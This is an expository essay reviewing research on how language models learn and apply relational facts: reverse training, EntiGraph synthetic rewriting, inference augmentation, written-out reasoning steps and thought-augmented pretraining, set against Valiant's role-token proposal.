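Relations can become explicit without a parser or new vocabulary. One option is to add ordinary sentences to the training text, so that the model reads each fact in several forms, sometimes with its consequences. Another is to let the model write intermediate conclusions as it answers a question. Unlike Valiant's recoding, both options have experimental support.

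### Adding sentences to the training text

Reverse training is the most mechanical kind of rewriting. A model that has learned a fact in one direction usually can't recall it in the other, so Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. To make the backwards copy, a program finds the names and reverses the word order everywhere except within them. A sentence about Tom Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise", so the model has to predict the son's name from the mother's. A second version cuts the text at random into short segments and reverses the order of the segments, so it doesn't need a program to find names.

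Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on descriptions of invented celebrities. When names always came before descriptions in training, the model never produced the name from the description after ordinary fine-tuning. It did so 89.7 percent of the time after training with reversal that kept names intact, and 99.0 percent with reversal of random segments. When descriptions came first and the model had to produce them from the names, only reversal of random segments helped much, raising accuracy from 4 to 70 percent.

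The gain was smaller in pretraining. One model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another was trained on half of that text in both directions. When asked to name the child of a celebrity's parent, the first model gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for 3.9 percent of questions, and the second did so for 10.4 percent. On standard tests, the second model averaged 47.6, against 49.4 for the first. Finding names took a lot of computation, so the researchers kept names intact in only 5 percent of the reversed text. Any scheme that analyses the whole web could face the same problem.

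Reversing a long passage may not let a model use each relation in it separately. In a test with artificial biographies, a model trained on reversed text could name a person from all six details about 99 percent of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. Reversing a very short sentence can also swap who did what. "Bob insulted Joe." becomes ". Joe insulted Bob", and only the misplaced full stop shows that the text runs backwards.

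Reversal also adds no conclusions. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that uses a language model to write new documents about the relations in a source document. The model first lists the people, places and concepts in the source, then discusses how pairs and triples of them are related there. Given Bob, Joe and Sue, it might write that Sue has reason to resent Bob for insulting her friend.

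Yang and colleagues' EntiGraph method used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books, 350 times the length of the source texts. They trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and asked it multiple-choice questions about the source texts without showing them to it. Accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Training on the source texts lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases raised it much less. When a search program retrieved passages from the source texts for the models, the original Llama model scored 60.4 percent and the EntiGraph-trained model scored 62.6 percent.

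Yang and colleagues explain the gain as a rearrangement of knowledge. If the source connects A with B and B with C, a synthetic document can connect A with C. Their mathematical model assumes that a language model memorises the links it reads and infers nothing. Each round picks two entities at random, and if a chain of links leads from the first to the second, the new text states the link from the first to everything along the chain. When there are many entities with an average of λ outgoing links each, the share of pairs that the model knows rises towards about

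(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

With two links per entity, this limit is about 63 percent, because no chain connects the other pairs. A more general version of the curve fits the measured accuracy closely. By this explanation, the gain comes from stating more conclusions in the text, and the model need not have learned any rule for drawing them.

EntiGraph works on one document at a time, so it would not connect an insult on one web page with a friendship on another. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) connected separate documents in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Their local method prompts a language model to restate and reverse each sentence. Their global method puts the whole training set in the prompt and asks the model what follows from one document given the others. They then add these inferences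 to the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Text it might add for "Bob insulted Joe." |
|---|---|
| Reverse training | . Joe insulted Bob |
| EntiGraph | A paragraph on how Bob's insult affects Joe and the rest of the story |
| Local inference | Joe was insulted by Bob. |
| Global inference, if another document says that Sue likes Joe | Bob insulted someone Sue likes. |

Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested whether it preferred the right answer to wrong ones. Adding inferences to the training text raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to nearly perfect. The added inferences also helped with syllogisms, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." A larger test used nonsense words for 110 categories of animals and objects. The added inferences again improved reversals and syllogisms, but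 questions about a category remained hard when the training text stated only which larger category it belonged to. Gemini did poorly on those questions even with the documents in its prompt, so it probably could not write many of the missing inferences for its own training.

The added text worked better when the researchers split it into single sentences and made each one a separate training example. They suggest that a model learns little from a statement it can predict from context. Recoded text may have the same weakness, since a role token and the verb beside it express the same fact.

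This kind of rewriting gives a model more facts about particular people. None of these tests directly measures whether it also teaches the model to apply the revenge rule to people who appear only after training.

### Turning one condition into small steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can apply a rule to people it has just read about. Suppose a story has 30 characters and the question is who might take revenge on Bob. To answer immediately, the model must search 812 ordered pairs of people for a pair, y and z, such that Bob insulted y and z likes y. If it first writes "Bob insulted Joe", it has chosen y from 29 people, and only 28 remain who might like Joe. After it writes "Sue likes Joe", the two facts are next to each other in the text, and the last step involves only Bob, Joe and Sue.

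The written "Joe" is also an ordinary token, the form from which the model has learned to start a look-up. This avoids the mismatch that may cause the failure on two-hop questions. But if Bob insulted five people, the model has to go through all five, and it can still miss one.

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, studied how training on written-out reasoning steps changes what a model learns. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on individual facts about 1,000 invented entities and on problems that combined several of these facts. The training problems covered 90 percent of the entities, and the test problems covered the other 10 percent. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write the relevant facts first, which for a two-hop question meant writing the bridge entity.

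| Task with held-out entities | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Follow two relations in a row | 0% | 100% |
| Find the highest or lowest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three by value | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four by value | 4% | 83% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |
| Find the entity that meets three conditions | 0% | 7% |

All the models were perfect on entities that had appeared in combined problems. The first row is the most relevant to relational rules. Karmim and colleagues' models could combine facts only about people who had appeared in two-hop text. Here, written-out reasoning removed that restriction within about 3,000 training steps, and the model learned a procedure that it could apply to other entities.

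The last two rows are harder to explain. The models often wrote the right list of candidates for each condition but failed to find the entity common to all the lists, even when the researchers rearranged the steps or added a counting step. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity. But attention is well suited to finding a token that occurs in two lists, so the failure may reflect what these models learned more than what a transformer can represent. A relational rule can require the same operation, such as a rule that only someone who likes Joe and owns a gun takes revenge.

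More entities also slowed learning when the model wrote out its steps. Pengmei and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out entities after t training steps roughly followed

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

where L is the final level, t₀ is the point at which accuracy reaches half of it, and k is the steepness. With the most combined problems in the training data, t₀ was about 55,000 steps for sorting three entities and 118,000 for sorting five, while L fell from 0.91 to 0.80. With fewer than a third as many combined problems, t₀ for three entities rose to 86,000.

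For part of their training, the models often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. For example, a model might wrongly write that Bob insulted Carl and still correctly name Sue. The gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy was larger for harder tasks and closed with further training. Written steps are therefore not reliable evidence of how a model reached its answer, especially early in training.

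Pengmei and colleagues also trained Mamba, whose computation grows only linearly with the length of the text, to pick the highest or lowest of several entities. Its accuracy on held-out entities stayed near zero with or without written steps. This result covers only one task and one model, but it doesn't support the idea that writing out intermediate facts would let a model that uses less computation learn such rules.

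### Thoughts in the pretraining text

Pengmei and colleagues' models learned from worked steps. Writers usually leave such steps out, so several groups have used language models to add the missing reasoning to web text. For example, if Bob calls his flatmate a fraud in one passage and Sue slashes Bob's tyres in a later one, the model might insert "The flatmate is Joe, whom Sue likes, so Sue is angry with Bob" between them. The text then states the condition of the revenge rule just before its conclusion, which is rare in ordinary prose.

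In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each part of a web page. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical pages with these additions. The model scored 25.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 5.7 percent when trained on the original pages and 19.4 percent when trained on paraphrases written as step-by-step reasoning. The paraphrases therefore produced about 70 percent of the gain without the inserted thoughts.

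Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, used a simpler method. They prompted an existing model to think through each document as an expert would, and added the result to the end of the document. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one using the original documents and the other using the longer versions. The second model was trained on only about a third as many documents, but scored 50.1 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, against 19.2 percent for the first. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 75.0 percent against 66.5.

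The thoughts can reveal what comes next. GPT-4o mini saw the passage that would follow each thought before writing it, so it could mention Sue's anger when it had already seen the part about the tyres. Valiant's analyser has the same problem if it labels a sentence using later ones. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) added a training stage that avoids this. The model first learned from text with inserted thoughts. It then saw only the beginning of a text, wrote its own thought and continuation, and was rewarded if another model judged the continuation close enough to the original.

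After further training on mathematics problems, this model averaged 38 percent on five tests of mathematics and science, compared with 12 percent for a model that went straight from pretraining to the mathematics problems.

These gains are large, but the tests mainly cover mathematics and general knowledge. They don't show whether a model has learned more rules about people, or can apply them to withheld combinations of relations. The thoughts also came from other capable models, so part of the gain may come from those models' knowledge. Ruan and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a model on thoughts it had generated itself. After a small amount of help at the start, the model improved over three rounds.

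### Who does the work, and what goes wrong?

| | Role tokens | Rewritten training text | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the relations | A parser or other analyser | Usually another language model | The model that answers |
| Extra work in use | Every text needs analysis and becomes up to about 10 times as long | None | Every question needs extra tokens |
| Extra text in training | Up to about 10 times the original length | 2 times for reverse training, about 3 for Wang and colleagues' thoughts, 350 for EntiGraph | Worked examples |
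| Typical error | A missing role or the wrong person | A false statement that the model then learns | A wrong step that later steps rely on |

The training figures are not directly comparable. EntiGraph expanded a small collection of books 350-fold, which would be impractical for the whole web. Rewriting makes the most sense for a limited body of text that people will ask many questions about, while role tokens would have to cover everything the model reads.

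Valiant's approach has the advantage in the first row of the table. An analyser only has to find the relations that a text states, and the rules are then learned from those relations. A model that rewrites the text must also draw the conclusions, so it must already know the revenge rule to write that Sue will be angry with Bob. Rewriting is therefore a good way to pass on rules that some model can already apply to facts in its prompt, but a less obvious way to discover new ones.

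Errors do less damage in written reasoning, because each one affects a single answer and a reader or a second model may notice it. A false sentence in the training text can affect every later answer about the person it describes, and a wrong role token can hide a relation from the model before it starts. However, more room to write doesn't guarantee a better result, as REL found when it raised the token limit.

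### Does relational information disappear between calls?

Valiant's other reason to prefer role tokens is that relations worked out inside the network are "certainly lost" from one call to the next.

A standard transformer that reads from left to right mostly keeps access to what it has computed about relations that the text states, because the keys and values of earlier positions remain available. Adding a token doesn't change them, so software that discarded them could recompute the same ones from the text. Patching experiments by Prakash and colleagues show that models use such states.

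The claim is more accurate about conclusions. Suppose a model with 32 layers works out at layer 20 that Sue has a motive for revenge. Later positions can read this from layer 21 onwards, but they cannot use it to start a look-up in layer 5. Models also never reach many of the possible conclusions, because they mostly combine stated relations only when a question requires it.

Writing "Sue has a motive for revenge on Bob" solves both problems. Valiant accepts that chain of thought links calls, so it is hard to see why the proposed architecture would "uniquely" carry the extra information forward.

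*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) combines written reasoning with internal states. Its model generates a short thought for each chunk of text, compresses the thought into a state and injects that state into its input. The model learns to write nothing for chunks that require no reasoning. This method carries conclusions forward without role tokens, but training requires an example of the right thought for every chunk that needs one.

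Valiant's objection applies fully to a model like BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. A new token can change the internal state at every position, so the model has to recompute everything from the text at each call. How much role tokens help between calls therefore depends heavily on the kind of network, which Valiant does not specify.

Role tokens are easier to score than free-form written reasoning because each token is either right or wrong. Researchers could measure how often a predicted Revenge¹ is correct and use the result to bound the error of a chain of rules. In free-form reasoning, models also sometimes write steps that contradict their answers. But a model could learn to write its conclusions in a fixed format, such as "Revenges(Sue, Bob)", which would be just as easy to score and would record who takes revenge on whom.
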